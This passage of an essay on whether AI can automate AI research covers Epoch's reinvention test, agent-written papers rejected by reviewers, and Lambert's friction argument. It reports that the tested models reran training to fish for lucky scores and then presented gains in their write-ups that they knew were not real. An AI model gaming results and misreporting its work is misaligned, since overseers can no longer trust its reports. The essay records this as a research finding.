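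For forecasts of self-improvement, the efficiency figure matters if a shortage of computing power for experiments is holding research back. The final result matters more if the goal is a method that nobody has found. In either case, people chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. Anthropic's essay on AI building itself similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose the goals.

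### A search for a method that people had already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They picked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper introducing it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new method that outperformed a strong existing one.

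This is close to a direct test of reachability. People had already found the method, so a path to an improvement of that size existed. The models didn't know the destination, unlike the program that searched for prompts to produce a chosen word, and no stronger model or person supplied intermediate steps. The budget was fixed, and the researchers measured the result themselves. The open questions were whether the models could find such a path and how much of the budget that would take.

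Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

The write-ups made the work look much better than it was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. The models knew that the extra gains weren't real and reported them anyway. A loop that relied on such reports would build on improvements that didn't exist, and if people have to check every result, that limits how fast the loop can run.

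Knowing about the human method didn't enable the models to match its result. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the best score of the models by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work, as well as coming up with one.

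The test covers one invention and one budget, so a failure within 3,000 hours doesn't show that the goal is out of reach, any more than a failed prompt search does. The standard is also demanding, because it compares the models with a published human success, and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. Nobody gave human researchers the same task and budget for comparison.

By contrast, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt, according to The Decoder. So the same model could do a substantial part of building another model using known methods, but it couldn't find a method as good as the one in Epoch's test.

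Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from finished but unpublished research, then asked the original authors to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. According to *Evaluations and Measurement*, Kirgis's team had also recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes a surprising result harder to explain away. Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who already have their own answer may be hard on a different one. But these reviewers knew the subject well enough to notice flaws that a fluent paper might hide from others.

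These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because METR measured what people and AI achieve together, while the other two studies measured what AI achieves alone. If AI does the engineering quickly and people choose the questions and discard the bad results, research can go twice as fast even though the AI's own papers would be rejected.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but argues that friction will keep the gains from compounding into a sudden takeoff. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can raise a single score, but building a leading model means balancing many goals, some of which have no good measure. Adding agents brings diminishing returns, because they repeat each other's work and someone still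 has to choose between their proposals. Computing power is also limited, and people in a large organisation compete over how to use it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how strong this kind of argument can be. Suppose AI can speed up 80% of the work of building a model. If it makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Making that part a hundred times as fast raises this only to about 4.8, and the overall speedup can't exceed five times while the other 20% takes as long as before.

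Friction doesn't necessarily stop the process, though. Chalmers's chain, in which each generation is 10% better than the last, takes 49 generations to improve a hundredfold. If friction lowers every gain to 9%, the chain takes 54. But if friction grows, so that each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the chain never gets beyond about 2.7 times its starting level. Lambert's conclusion therefore depends on showing that the losses grow from round to round, not just that they exist.

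The losses clearly exist. Cotra estimates that a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work only doubles the pace of progress. It is much less clear that the losses are growing fast enough to stop self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment, made months after Lambert wrote, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against Lambert in the short run, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so nobody outside can judge how thorough it was.

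Over a longer period, Lambert's argument holds only if some part of the work stays slow. The parts most likely to stay slow are choosing what to work on, recognising a promising idea and noticing when a result is wrong. Models were still doing these badly in 2026. The 20% in the example might stay the same for years, or it might shrink with each new model. If it fell to 10%, the limit would rise from five to ten. Epoch plans to repeat and expand its test, and a series of results on inventions that the models haven't seen would show fairly directly whether that share is shrinking.
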